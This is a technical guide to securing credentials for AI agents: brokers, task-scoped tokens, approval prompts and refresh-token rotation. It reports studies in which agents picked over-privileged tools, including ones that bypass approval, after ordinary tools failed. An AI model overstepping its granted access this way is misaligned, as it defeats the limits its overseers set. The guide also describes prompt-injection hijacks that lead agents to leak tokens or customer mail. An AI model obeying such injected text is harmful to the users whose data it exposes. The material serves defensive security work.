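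| Claude Desktop | Keys in an unencrypted configuration file, or in the system's credential store for extensions that mark them as sensitive |
| VS Code | Encrypted storage, if the configuration uses input prompts |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The system's credential store, if the user selects `keyring` |
| Cline, a VS Code extension | MCP settings in an unencrypted file, which VS Code's settings sync may upload to the cloud |

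In 2025, VS Code added prompts that ask for a secret once and then encrypt it, and Anthropic gave Claude Desktop extensions a "sensitive" setting that encrypts a value with the operating system's storage. But Netwrix found that other macOS accounts could often still read Claude Desktop's ordinary configuration file and Cursor's conversation logs. Netwrix also cites a Trend Micro finding that 48% of 19,402 MCP servers recommended storing credentials in plain text.

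Users can correct a file's permissions themselves. On Linux and macOS, `chmod 600 <file>` restricts the file to its owner. On Windows, the Windows Subsystem for Linux may ignore Windows' protections and let every Linux process read the file.

File permissions keep out other accounts, but the agent usually runs under the user's own. An agent with terminal access can open a file that only the user may read, and so can malware that the user has started. Encryption prevents a thief from reading a credential in a backup or on a stolen disk. It gives less protection against other programs under the same account, because the system has to decrypt the credential for the program that uses it. According to Netwrix, any malicious VS Code extension can read other extensions' secrets. Cyata's *A sequel to our MCP security deep-dive* describes a similar weakness in Claude Desktop. An extension could copy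 another extension's encrypted value into its own settings, and after a restart Claude would decrypt the value and pass it to the first extension. Anthropic may have fixed this since.

A personal assistant with a few narrow tools and no terminal can reasonably keep its tokens in the system's credential store, but an agent that runs code or reads files needs its credentials kept where it can't access them.

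### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a trusted component that holds tokens and adds them to requests, so that the agent never sees them. It keeps a record for each connection, often called a connector, which contains the service's address, the credential, and how to attach it to a request. The agent knows only the connector's name. When the support agent marks a ticket urgent, the process goes like this:

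1. The agent asks the broker to use the connector `tickets` and describes the change it wants.
2. The broker identifies the agent and checks that it may use this connector.
3. The broker compares the destination with the address in the record and refuses to send the token anywhere else. A stricter broker also checks the type of request and its arguments.
4. The broker adds the token and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
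5. When the ticket system replies, the broker removes any headers or error text that repeat the token, and returns the rest.
6. The broker logs the agent, the connector and the outcome, but not the token.

The agent's request and the one that reaches the ticket system might look like this:

```
From the agent to the broker:
  {"connector": "tickets", "method": "PATCH",
   "path": "/tickets/4812", "body": {"priority": "urgent"}}

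From the broker to the ticket system:
  PATCH /tickets/4812 HTTP/1.1
  Host: tickets.example.com
  Authorization: Bearer REAL_TOKEN

  {"priority": "urgent"}
```

Without the destination check, a hijacked agent could use the broker to send an authenticated request to the attacker's website, and the attacker could read the token in the headers. The broker must also not attach the token when following a redirect from the ticket system to another host.

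A remote MCP server helps keep tokens away from the agent because it stores its upstream credential on a machine the agent can't read. A local server usually runs under the same account as the agent, so the separation is much weaker.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company adopted a broker for its hosted agents. The code Claude wrote originally ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could steal them just by injecting an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic now keeps OAuth tokens for MCP servers in a separate vault. Claude calls MCP tools through a proxy. The proxy receives a token for the current session, uses it to look up the credentials in the vault, and makes the call.

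Anthropic considered relying on narrow scopes instead, but thought this would mean guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. That is a good reason to keep the token out of the model's reach, but not to give it broader permissions. The proxy uses whatever permissions the token has, so a hijacked agent can exploit any unnecessary ones.

Maiti's healthcare agents use a smaller version, where each agent has its own proxy in a neighbouring container. The agent sends requests to a local address, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them. The proxy also limits where requests can go, how often they can be sent and how large they can be. Someone who takes over the agent can send requests through the proxy but can't steal the keys.

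### A test of one broker

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether code in an agent's sandbox could find the credentials that a broker was using on the agent's behalf. In the title of their paper, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, "tokens" means the pieces of text that a language model processes. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker they tested, Corvic Security Vault.

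The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, both with Python code in the product's normal sandbox. One had a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other had a connector for GitHub. They decided in advance what result each probe should give.

All 16 security probes gave the expected result. In one, the code made an authenticated request to GitHub, although it had no credential and supplied no `Authorization` header. That probe matters because a sandbox with no network access would have passed most of the others. The researchers found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, and none of 12 common credential files existed. They also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. OpenAI's interface rejected a request for lack of authentication even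 while the GitHub connector was attached, so the broker hadn't sent the GitHub token there. Requests to the internal addresses where cloud providers serve credentials timed out.

The FRED connector failed because the broker put the key in a header instead of the URL, and FRED rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but a team that moves its keys into a broker has to retest each connection, because the broker may not send each key in the way the service requires.

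Sixteen probes of one product are a functional check and can't show how often brokers in general leak. The researchers didn't test redirects, the capture of refresh tokens, or a compromised service, and they didn't verify how the vault encrypts its contents or separates its customers. Their probes looked for credentials from inside the sandbox, and no attacker tried to manipulate a model.

The researchers also estimated how much the broker reduces various threats. They rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. These are their own judgements, but the differences between the threats are plausible:

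| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential found where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Prompt injection through outside text | 25 | 12 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

### What a hijacked agent can still do

The broker barely reduces the last of these risks because it doesn't change what the token permits. If injected text leads the support agent to copy customers' mail into the billing channel, the requests to read the mail and to post it both come from the right agent and go to the right service, so the broker adds the tokens and forwards both requests.

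A broker can stop some of this if it checks more than a request's destination. For the support agent, it could accept only changes to a ticket's priority and status, limit how many messages the agent may read in an hour, and require a person's approval for bulk exports. As with a filtering MCP server, these rules must be outside the agent's control.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of Python that checks every call against the permissions granted to that agent. When one agent delegates work to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that can have fewer permissions than the original but never more. The broker signs each token with a secret that the agents don't have, so they can't remove a restriction. In the researchers' simulation, four attacks succeeded against an ordinary setup and failed against the broker: a confused deputy attack, use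 of a stolen token, privilege escalation and a compromised sub-agent. The researchers chose both the attacks and the defence, so the result mainly shows that the design works as intended. A fully hijacked agent can still do anything its own grant allows.

An agent can also leak data without going through the broker. Pluto Security considered the vault the strongest security feature of Anthropic's hosted agents, but found that the sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default. A hijacked agent could read a customer's message through the vault's proxy and send it to the attacker in an ordinary web request. Maiti's system blocks this route with a network rule that lets each agent connect only to listed services. For a support agent, that list may need only the model's provider and the broker.

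### One central store or many small ones

A gateway in front of a company's MCP servers can act as a broker for the whole company by also holding the credentials for the services behind them. An administrator can then replace a key in one place instead of searching for eight copies on each machine. The gateway can record every call in the same format, and switching off a connector cuts off every agent that uses it.

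The disadvantage of a central broker, as with a third party's remote server, is that an intruder may get every credential at once. If 200 employees each keep five agent credentials on a laptop, malware on one laptop can steal five. With the credentials in a broker, the same malware may steal none, but someone who breaks into the broker can take all 1,000.

GitGuardian found a flaw of this kind at Smithery, a popular registry that also hosts MCP servers. A bug in how Smithery built its servers let outsiders read a restricted file containing a token with far too many permissions. With that token, an attacker could have run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reached the keys of thousands of customers. In 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorized access to its users' stored secrets and advised users to replace them.

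GitGuardian recommends that MCP servers request credentials from the client as needed instead of storing their own. This keeps a shared server from accumulating every user's keys, but it puts the keys back on users' machines, where GitGuardian also found many copies. The approach works better when the client gets short-lived tokens from a secure store than when it reads static keys from a file.

For a shared agent such as the support desk's, a broker run by the company itself is usually the better compromise, provided somebody is responsible for maintaining it. A breach at a vendor then doesn't expose the company's tokens, and only the company's own tokens are at risk if its broker is breached. The company can limit the damage further by giving each department a separate store and by letting administrators replace credentials but not read them. Some authorization servers can also restrict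 where a token works. Winterford and colleagues note that Okta can issue access tokens that are valid only from a given range of network addresses. If that range covers only the broker, a copied token won't work from anywhere else.

A small team with no one to run a broker may still be safer with a reputable hosted one than with keys scattered across laptops. The team should ask how the vendor separates customers, who can read the stored tokens, and how quickly the team could revoke them all. It also needs a plan for outages, which would stop every agent that depends on the broker.

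### Changing a local server's configuration

Here is a VS Code configuration for a local ticket server, with the key written into the file:

```
{
  "servers": {
    "tickets": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "tickets-mcp",
      "env": {"TICKETS_TOKEN": "REAL_TOKEN"}
    }
  }
}
```

VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* gives `.vscode/mcp.json` in the project folder as one location for this file, so developers can easily commit it with their code. The safer version contains only a reference:

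```
{
  "inputs": [
    {"type": "promptString",
     "id": "tickets_token",
     "description": "Token for the support project",
     "password": true}
  ],
  "servers": {
    "tickets": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "tickets-mcp",
      "env": {"TICKETS_TOKEN": "${input:tickets_token}"}
    }
  }
}
```

VS Code asks each user for the token once and stores it encrypted, so the team can share the file. HashiCorp's *Run the Vault MCP server with Docker* uses the same pattern. This keeps the token out of the file and the repository, but doesn't protect it in the running program, because the server still receives it in an environment variable.

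Other clients need a different format. Cursor silently ignores the `inputs` list, according to a reply in *Secure secret handing for MCPs*, a thread on Cursor's forum. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* describes references to environment variables, such as `${TICKETS_TOKEN}`. If the variable is missing, Claude Code shows a warning but still loads the server with the reference in place of the token. Setting the variable in `.bashrc` only moves the token to another unencrypted file. Astrix's open-source MCP Secret Wrapper avoids this by fetching the token from Amazon's secret store each time it starts the server.

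Whichever format the team uses, it should also create a new token and revoke the old one. Git keeps earlier versions of the file, so anyone with access to the repository can still find the old token.

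## Granting access for one task at a time

Even with narrowed credentials, the support agent can reach the whole support mailbox and every ticket in the support project. Over a year it may need all of that access, because nobody knows in advance which customer will write, but a single request requires very little of it. If an employee types "Mark ticket 4812 urgent", the agent only has to change one field of one ticket, which requires no access to mail or chat. But if an attacker hijacks the agent through text in that ticket, the attacker can use all of the agent's access.

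The longer request from the start, about the customer billed twice, needs more, but still only a small part:

| | Access the agent always holds | Access this request needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | 30,000 readable messages | A search, then one customer's messages |
| Tickets | 18,000 editable tickets | The priority of one ticket |
| Chat | Unlimited posts to the billing channel | One post |

Unused access is common outside AI too. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. They also explain why a narrower permanent token doesn't solve the problem for agents. A coding agent that summarizes the issues in one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools. Its next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires permission to change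 code, and the one after may involve another repository. A team that has to replace the token for each task will soon create one that covers everything.

### From a request to a short-lived grant

Task-scoped access gives the agent permissions for one task and withdraws them afterwards. For "Mark ticket 4812 urgent", it could work like this:

1. The host sends the employee's request to a trusted component outside the agent, before the agent reads any mail or tickets.
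2. The component works out what the task needs, which is permission to change the priority of ticket 4812.
3. It compares the result with a fixed limit that an administrator has set, such as "support project only, no deletion".
4. An authorization server or credential broker issues a token with those permissions and a lifetime of ten minutes.
5. The agent calls the update tool. The MCP server or broker compares the ticket number and the field with the grant, and refuses any other change.
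6. Access ends when the task is finished or the ten minutes are up, whichever comes first.

MCP's step-up flow covers only part of this, because it adds scopes when a call needs them but doesn't remove them afterwards.

The component in step 2 can be a trained classifier or a separate language model, but a support desk with a dozen kinds of task can use a fixed table:

| Task | Grant | Lifetime |
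|---|---|---|
| Change a ticket's priority | The priority field of the named ticket | 10 minutes |
| Summarize a customer's case | Read that customer's messages and tickets | 30 minutes |
| Notify billing | One post to the billing channel | 5 minutes |

Using a table eliminates the risk of misinterpreting a request, and an administrator can review the table in a few minutes, but somebody has to add a row for each new kind of task.

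If a grant is too narrow, the agent's call fails and the agent has to handle the refusal. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad and task-scoped tokens by replaying decisions that agents had made after reading injected text. The scoped tokens never blocked a permitted request. After a refusal, agents continued safely in anywhere from 83 of 154 attempts with a Mistral model to 113 of 113 with Qwen3. The test didn't establish whether the agents then finished their original tasks.

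Data the agent has read stays in the model's context for the rest of the conversation, even after the agent's access ends. If the agent summarizes one customer's case and then handles another's ticket in the same conversation, instructions in the second ticket could lead it to reveal the first customer's data. The host should therefore start each task with an empty context.

### Why the agent can't choose its own permissions

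A hijacked agent would request whatever permissions the attacker wanted. If a separate component instead grants permissions based only on the employee's request, the attacker can't influence the grant, because that component never reads the attacker's text.

This protection is weaker when a task starts with an incoming message instead of an employee. If the component reads a customer's mail to decide what the agent needs, the customer is in effect writing the task description. Noyan (2026) acknowledges in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that a classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has tampered with the description. For tasks that start automatically, a fixed grant for each type of event is safer, regardless of the message's content.

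Agents also choose more power than they need when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a test called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three are ordinary tools, and three have more privilege than the task requires, such as administrator access or a way around an approval step. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions. The researchers counted how often an agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

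Six of the eleven models chose a more powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

General safety training didn't reliably help. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of over-powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at reducing the use of such tools worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. The tools were simulated and the models aren't the newest, so the rates may not apply to a current agent in a real ticket system.

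In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October, adding a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". The labels reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models used one later instead. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it switched to a powerful tool after one ordinary tool returned an error. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. When the prompt also included an instruction to prefer low privilege and retry, it called the first tool again, and that worked.

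With both the labels and the instruction, that model completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool under any condition, but with the ordinary prompt it completed only 19.9% of tasks, mostly because it reported the errors and stopped. Since temporary errors cause so much of this behaviour, a client could retry failed calls before the model sees the error.

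Labels and training can't enforce a limit. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use less authority and reduced its excess use of authority by 6.99 percentage points on 400 tasks. They conclude that such training doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxing. If the agent's token doesn't permit the administrator's tool, the agent can't use that tool even if it chooses to.

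### Predicting permissions with a classifier

In September 2026, Noyan tested a system that grants a permission only if three checks allow it. First, a fixed limit for each department removes permissions its staff never need. A classifier then reads the task description and predicts which of the remaining permissions the task requires. Finally, a set of rules removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy allows them for that department.

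The data consisted of 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Training took about fourteen minutes on one modest graphics processor.

Noyan measured the reduction in exposure by giving each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. All 15 together weigh 31:

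```
exposure removed = weight of the permissions withheld / 31

department limits alone:     8.65 / 31 = 27.9%
with the classifier added:  26.15 / 31 = 84.4%
```

The baseline of 31 assumes that every agent holds every permission, which overstates the system's benefit. Many companies already limit access by department, which reduces the weight to 22.35. The classifier removed 17.5 of that, or 78.3%, which is the fairer estimate of what it would add.

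At the recommended settings, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and the department limits raised this to 23%. These mistakes count as reductions in exposure, because the measure includes every permission withheld, needed or not. No setting met both conditions that Noyan had set for real use before the experiment: fewer than 10% of tasks lacking a necessary permission, and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90.

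Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model given six examples, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. RoBERTa-large granted an unnecessary permission in 23% at the same settings. A support desk would have to decide which error it prefers. Missing permissions interrupt employees, who may ask for the old permanent access back, while unnecessary ones give an attacker more access.

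The rules against dangerous combinations of permissions removed nothing further while the classifier was working. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5–13.6% in three departments but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests applying such rules when the agent tries to use the second permission.

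The 84.4% figure measures permissions withheld, not attacks prevented, because the experiment included no attacker. The permissions were also coarse. For example, `email_read` covers the whole mailbox, so a hijacked agent could still read every message even if the grant was predicted correctly.

### Deriving the exact calls from the request

A scope can permit money transfers in general but can't limit the agent to paying $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting scopes more finely won't fix this, because there are too many possible amounts and recipients, and some values aren't known until the task is under way. The paper's system, PAuth, instead has each server work out which calls the user's request implies.

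Suppose a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it exceeds $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The user signs the request so that the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy. At Chase, a language model that sees only the request and the list of tools translates it into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the part that concerns Chase, which in simplified form is:

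```
balance = Citi.getBalance(my card)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from my account, to my card, balance / 4)
```

When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature and a record of which call produced the number. The agent passes all of this to Chase with the payment. Chase checks the signature, divides the balance by four and accepts a $300 payment to the card. If a hijacked agent tries to pay $301, or to pay John, Chase asks the user first.

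The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and asked the user about each one. It ran 71 of the 100 original tasks without asking the user, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. Translating a task cost $0.002 to $0.038, and each server has to do it once per task.

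The 634 calls show that the matching works, but they don't show how people respond to the prompts. A user who approves everything would approve the $301 payment too. The translation is also a weak point. All four language models produced correct programs for every task, but the researchers expect occasional errors on more complex requests. Because PAuth prompts the user about any unexpected call, most of these errors would cause an unnecessary prompt rather than an unnoticed breach.

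PAuth suits some of the support agent's tasks better than others. "Mark ticket 4812 urgent" translates into exactly one call, but for "Mark her ticket urgent," a model first has to read the mail to find out who she is, and a server can't predict the result. The agent could look up the ticket in a separate read-only task and then propose a request with the number in it, but the employee would have to check that number. Replies to customers are harder still, because no server can predict what a model will write, so each reply would need approval.

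Every connected server also receives the full text of the request, including details it may not need. Few services are likely to add such a system soon, so the researchers suggest a trusted proxy for those that don't. The proxy would be a credential broker that also checks each call against the user's request. It protects the service only as long as nobody breaks into the proxy.

### Leases and budgets

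A long task may need different permissions at different stages. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose giving the agent a small permanent set and letting it borrow more on time-limited leases. The owner sets an outer limit on what the agent may borrow, and the organization forbids certain combinations of permissions. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. When a lease expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its permanent set.

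The cost per minute depends on how much the agent has borrowed and how close it is to a forbidden combination:

```
cost per minute = s × sum over borrowed permissions of  (h × w)
s = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

Here w is the power of a permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking. φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The main forbidden combination, which closely resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data out. The value of s is 1.5 when the session contains one of these three and 3 when it contains two, and the system always refuses the third.

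In the proposal's example, an agent repairs a build in a public repository. It has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so reading code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write permission adds a second element of the forbidden combination and raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent uses 93 units if it gets temporary write access only when it is ready to make the change, compared with 240 if it holds both permissions for 20 minutes.

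If injected text later tells the agent to collect private code and publish it, the budget limits the agent to eight private repositories, and the ban on combining these actions stops it from publishing anything. These numbers come from a simulation whose settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea. They haven't tested the approach on working agents.

The budget limits how long an agent holds access, but copying a secret takes seconds. Where the damage would be permanent, the researchers therefore recommend a complete ban or approval for each use. Under a strict version of the ban, the support agent would also need an exception for nearly every task, because it reads strangers' mail and customers' private data and then has to change a ticket. It might help to have one agent read the mail and return only a ticket number and a priority, and have another that never sees the mail make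 the change.

None of these systems settles which permissions to grant when, as Xu found, several different sets would each be just enough for a task.

### Standards that could carry such a grant

OAuth has extensions that can describe and pass on a grant for one task. Rich Authorization Requests let a client ask for a structured description of what it wants to do instead of a named scope. Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another, for example for a narrower one that works at only one server. Together, they could produce the grant for ticket 4812, shown here without the encoding that web requests need:

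```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=EMPLOYEE_TOKEN
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https://tickets-mcp.example.com
&authorization_details=[{"type": "ticket_update",
                         "identifier": "4812",
                         "actions": ["set_priority"]}]
```

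The authorization server checks that the employee may change this ticket and returns a token that contains the `authorization_details`. The ticket server must read these details and refuse any request they don't allow. There is no common vocabulary for tickets, so `ticket_update` works only if both servers define it. The trusted component, not the agent, must request the token, because a hijacked agent that held the employee's broad token could exchange it for any grant or use it directly.

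Once the ticket server accepts a request, that request may set off further calls between a company's internal programs. A Transaction Token carries the user's identity and the details of the original request through those calls, so that each program can check them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post on AI agent identity by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the aim as making sure that authority shrinks as one program delegates to another.

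Millstone and colleagues point out that these standards work only if the authorization service can identify the agent's assignment and every system behind it enforces its decision. Sharma and colleagues add that a Rich Authorization Request must contain concrete values when the client submits it. A five-step task in which each step depends on the last could therefore need five requests.

The larger obstacle is the lack of support in ordinary mail, ticket and chat services. Gmail, Outlook, Slack and Jira document no permission that can be limited to a single message or ticket, so a team should assume that these services won't accept the grant above unless a vendor's documentation says otherwise. GitHub comes closest, with its own mechanism. A GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

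A company can still use the standards between its own authorization server and its own MCP server. The token that the agent's client presents then names ticket 4812, and the MCP server enforces that limit. The server's upstream credential stays as broad as before, so the grant doesn't limit anyone who steals it.

### When a person should approve a change

Approval helps most when a change is rare, hard to undo and easy to judge from what is on the screen. An employee can tell whether a $40 refund to a named customer is right, but can't usefully judge a request to "allow ticket access" or the nineteenth priority change in one morning.

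NIST warns that too many permission requests cause consent fatigue. It compares them to attacks in which criminals who already have a password send login notifications until the victim approves one to make them stop. Users of an agent that constantly asks for permission likewise learn to click "allow", and the record of their approval is then weak evidence of what they intended.

There is some evidence that this happens. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, described earlier, few refused even a clearly dangerous command. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness because most of the requests may have been reasonable.

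Suppose the support agent handles 200 tickets a day and makes three changes to each, and one ticket in 20 involves a refund. Asking before every change would produce 600 prompts, more than one a minute over an eight-hour day. If the agent can change priorities freely and has to ask only about refunds, an employee sees ten prompts a day and has time to read them. Narrow grants make this possible, because a wrong priority on one ticket does little harm and anyone can reverse it.

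The approval prompt has to show the actual call, including the recipient and the full text of any message. A trusted component should write the prompt, because a hijacked agent could describe a data leak as a routine update. Millstone and colleagues add that the approval should travel through a channel the agent can't read or forge, and should apply only to the exact request that was pending. In their design, an unanswered request expires and counts as refused.

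Approving a whole task once can replace many small decisions. In Sharma and colleagues' test, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five, so approving each call would have meant checking intermediate values that the user never mentioned. NIST points to a similar idea, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the agent in advance. It also warns that agents can request passwords or other credentials by misusing MCP's feature for asking users questions. Employees should never enter credentials in these prompts.

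### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued in 2026 with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, recommends limiting each agent's access to the exact resources, operations and period of time its task requires. Under the guidance, credentials should expire when the task is done, and the organization should revoke any extra permissions as soon as the part of the task that needs them is finished. High-impact actions should require credentials issued just before use.

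The agencies also want a central policy service to check every request while the agent is running. In one of their examples, an organization lets an agent sort support tickets and look up customer accounts, and adds another company's scheduling tool without reviewing its privileges. The system checks permissions at start-up and reuses the result for later requests. When an attacker takes over the scheduling tool, the agent can therefore still use sensitive account functions. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request could have stopped the account changes, and stronger separation between the agents could have protected the refunds.

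Under the guidance, agents must not change their own privileges, and they may delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also recommend cryptographic checks that nobody has altered a task's definition. The user's signature in PAuth serves this purpose.

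The guidance doesn't measure how much any of these steps reduces harm. Its most restrictive recommendation is that organizations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A mailbox full of customers' personal details is sensitive, so a support desk that followed this recommendation strictly might let its agent sort messages by sender and subject but not open them.

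## Rotating credentials without breaking the agent

Gmail, Slack and Jira don't issue credentials for one message or one ticket, so an agent usually keeps some credentials long after the task that needed them. Rotation replaces such a credential with a new one and disables the old one. This limits how long a thief can use a copy if nobody notices the theft, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent.

### How much time a thief loses

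Suppose a team replaces a key every T days. A thief copies the key at a random moment, and the team discovers the theft and revokes the key D days later, where D is at most T. The thief loses access when the team discovers the theft or when it next replaces the key on schedule, whichever comes first.

Let r be the number of days from the theft to the next replacement. It is equally likely to be anything between 0 and T. If r is less than D, the thief has r days of access, and otherwise D days. The average is:

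```
expected exposure = (1/T) × (integral of r from 0 to D)  +  D × (T − D)/T
                  = D²/(2T)  +  D − D²/T
                  = D − D²/(2T)
```

If a credential is replaced every 90 days and its theft is discovered after 10, the thief can use it for an average of 10 − 100/180, or about 9.4 days. The replacement schedule shortens the thief's access by only about 13 hours.

If nobody discovers the theft, the thief's access ends only when the credential is replaced, and the average exposure is T/2, or 30 minutes for an access token that lasts one hour. A short lifetime doesn't replace narrow access, because a thief who reads ten messages a second could still copy 18,000 messages in 30 minutes, more than half of the support mailbox in the earlier example. If the team has archived all but the latest 9,000 messages, the thief could copy everything that remains in 15 minutes.

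| Credential replaced | Theft discovered after 10 days | After 60 days | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 days | 60 days | No limit |
| Every 365 days | 9.9 days | 55.1 days | 182.5 days |
| Every 90 days | 9.4 days | 40 days | 45 days |
| Every 30 days | 8.3 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

The averages are too optimistic for a key that leaks the day somebody creates it, for example because they commit a file containing it. The thief may then have nearly the full T days. The formula also assumes that the thief can't copy the replacement key, but malware that stays on an employee's laptop can take it from the same file as the old one.

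### Why a short access token isn't enough

Arcade, a company that makes software for connecting agents to services, says MCP access tokens typically last 15 minutes to an hour. The client often receives a refresh token too, so that the user doesn't have to sign in again each time the access token expires. If a thief copies both, the access token's expiry hardly matters, because the thief can use the refresh token to get another one. If the refresh token works for 90 days and nobody discovers the theft, the average exposure is 45 days instead of 30 minutes.

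How easily a thief can use a stolen refresh token depends on the client. A hosted agent may have to present its own secret to the authorization server at every refresh, so the thief would need that secret too. A desktop application is usually a "public client", meaning it can't reliably keep a secret, so the refresh token alone is enough.

Some authorization servers issue refresh tokens only to clients that request the `offline_access` scope. Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, a client may add this scope if the authorization server lists it, but an MCP server shouldn't ask for it, because no tool needs a refresh token to work. An assistant that runs only while its owner is at the keyboard could do without a refresh token by leaving out the scope and asking the owner to sign in again.

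The authorization server can also refuse to issue long-lived tokens. Clients supply their own registration details, so a malicious client can register as one that uses refresh tokens. A Model Context Protocol proposal therefore lets authorization servers apply further checks, such as a list of trusted domains, before issuing long-lived tokens.

### Refresh-token rotation and reuse detection

Authorization servers can make a stolen refresh token less useful by replacing it each time the client uses it. Suppose the support agent's client holds access token A1 and refresh token R1:

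1. A1 expires, and the MCP server answers the next request with a 401.
2. The client sends R1 to the authorization server.
3. The authorization server returns A2 and R2. It marks R1 as used and records that R1 and R2 come from the same consent.
4. The client saves R2 and repeats its request with A2.
5. If anyone sends R1 again, the authorization server knows that two parties have had it. It can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes R2 and every other refresh token from that consent.
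6. The employee has to sign in and approve the agent again.

If a thief copies R1 and tries it after the agent has refreshed, the authorization server rejects it and detects the reuse. But suppose the thief uses R1 first, at 10:20, and the agent's own access token expires at 11:00. The thief receives A2 and R2 and can keep refreshing until the agent sends R1 at 11:00, when the authorization server revokes the whole set. The thief's latest access token may then work for up to another hour if the MCP server checks only its signature and expiry time.

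Detection therefore depends on the real agent refreshing too. If nobody uses the agent from Friday evening to Monday morning, a thief can refresh all weekend without triggering an alarm. If the company has abandoned the agent but left it connected, the alarm may never go off. The authorization server should set a final expiry date for the whole series of refresh tokens, and the team should disconnect agents it no longer uses.

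#### When two processes refresh at once

Reuse detection can also lock out an agent when no token has been stolen. Suppose two copies of the support agent share one set of tokens, and both receive a 401 at 11:00. The first sends R1 and gets R2. The second also sends R1 a few milliseconds later. The authorization server treats this as theft and revokes R2, so neither copy can continue. A single process can be locked out the same way if the network loses the reply containing R2 and the client tries R1 again.

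The simplest remedy is to let only one process refresh each connection, which a credential broker can do for all of them. Processes that share a token store can use a lock instead:

```
take the lock for this connection
read the stored tokens again
if the access token has more than 60 seconds left:
    use it
else:
    send the refresh token
    save the new refresh token and access token
release the lock
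```

The second line matters most. A process that has waited for the lock may still have the old tokens in memory, so it must check whether another process has already replaced them. Another solution is to give each copy of the agent its own consent and refresh tokens. An alarm then stops only one copy, and the logs show which one.

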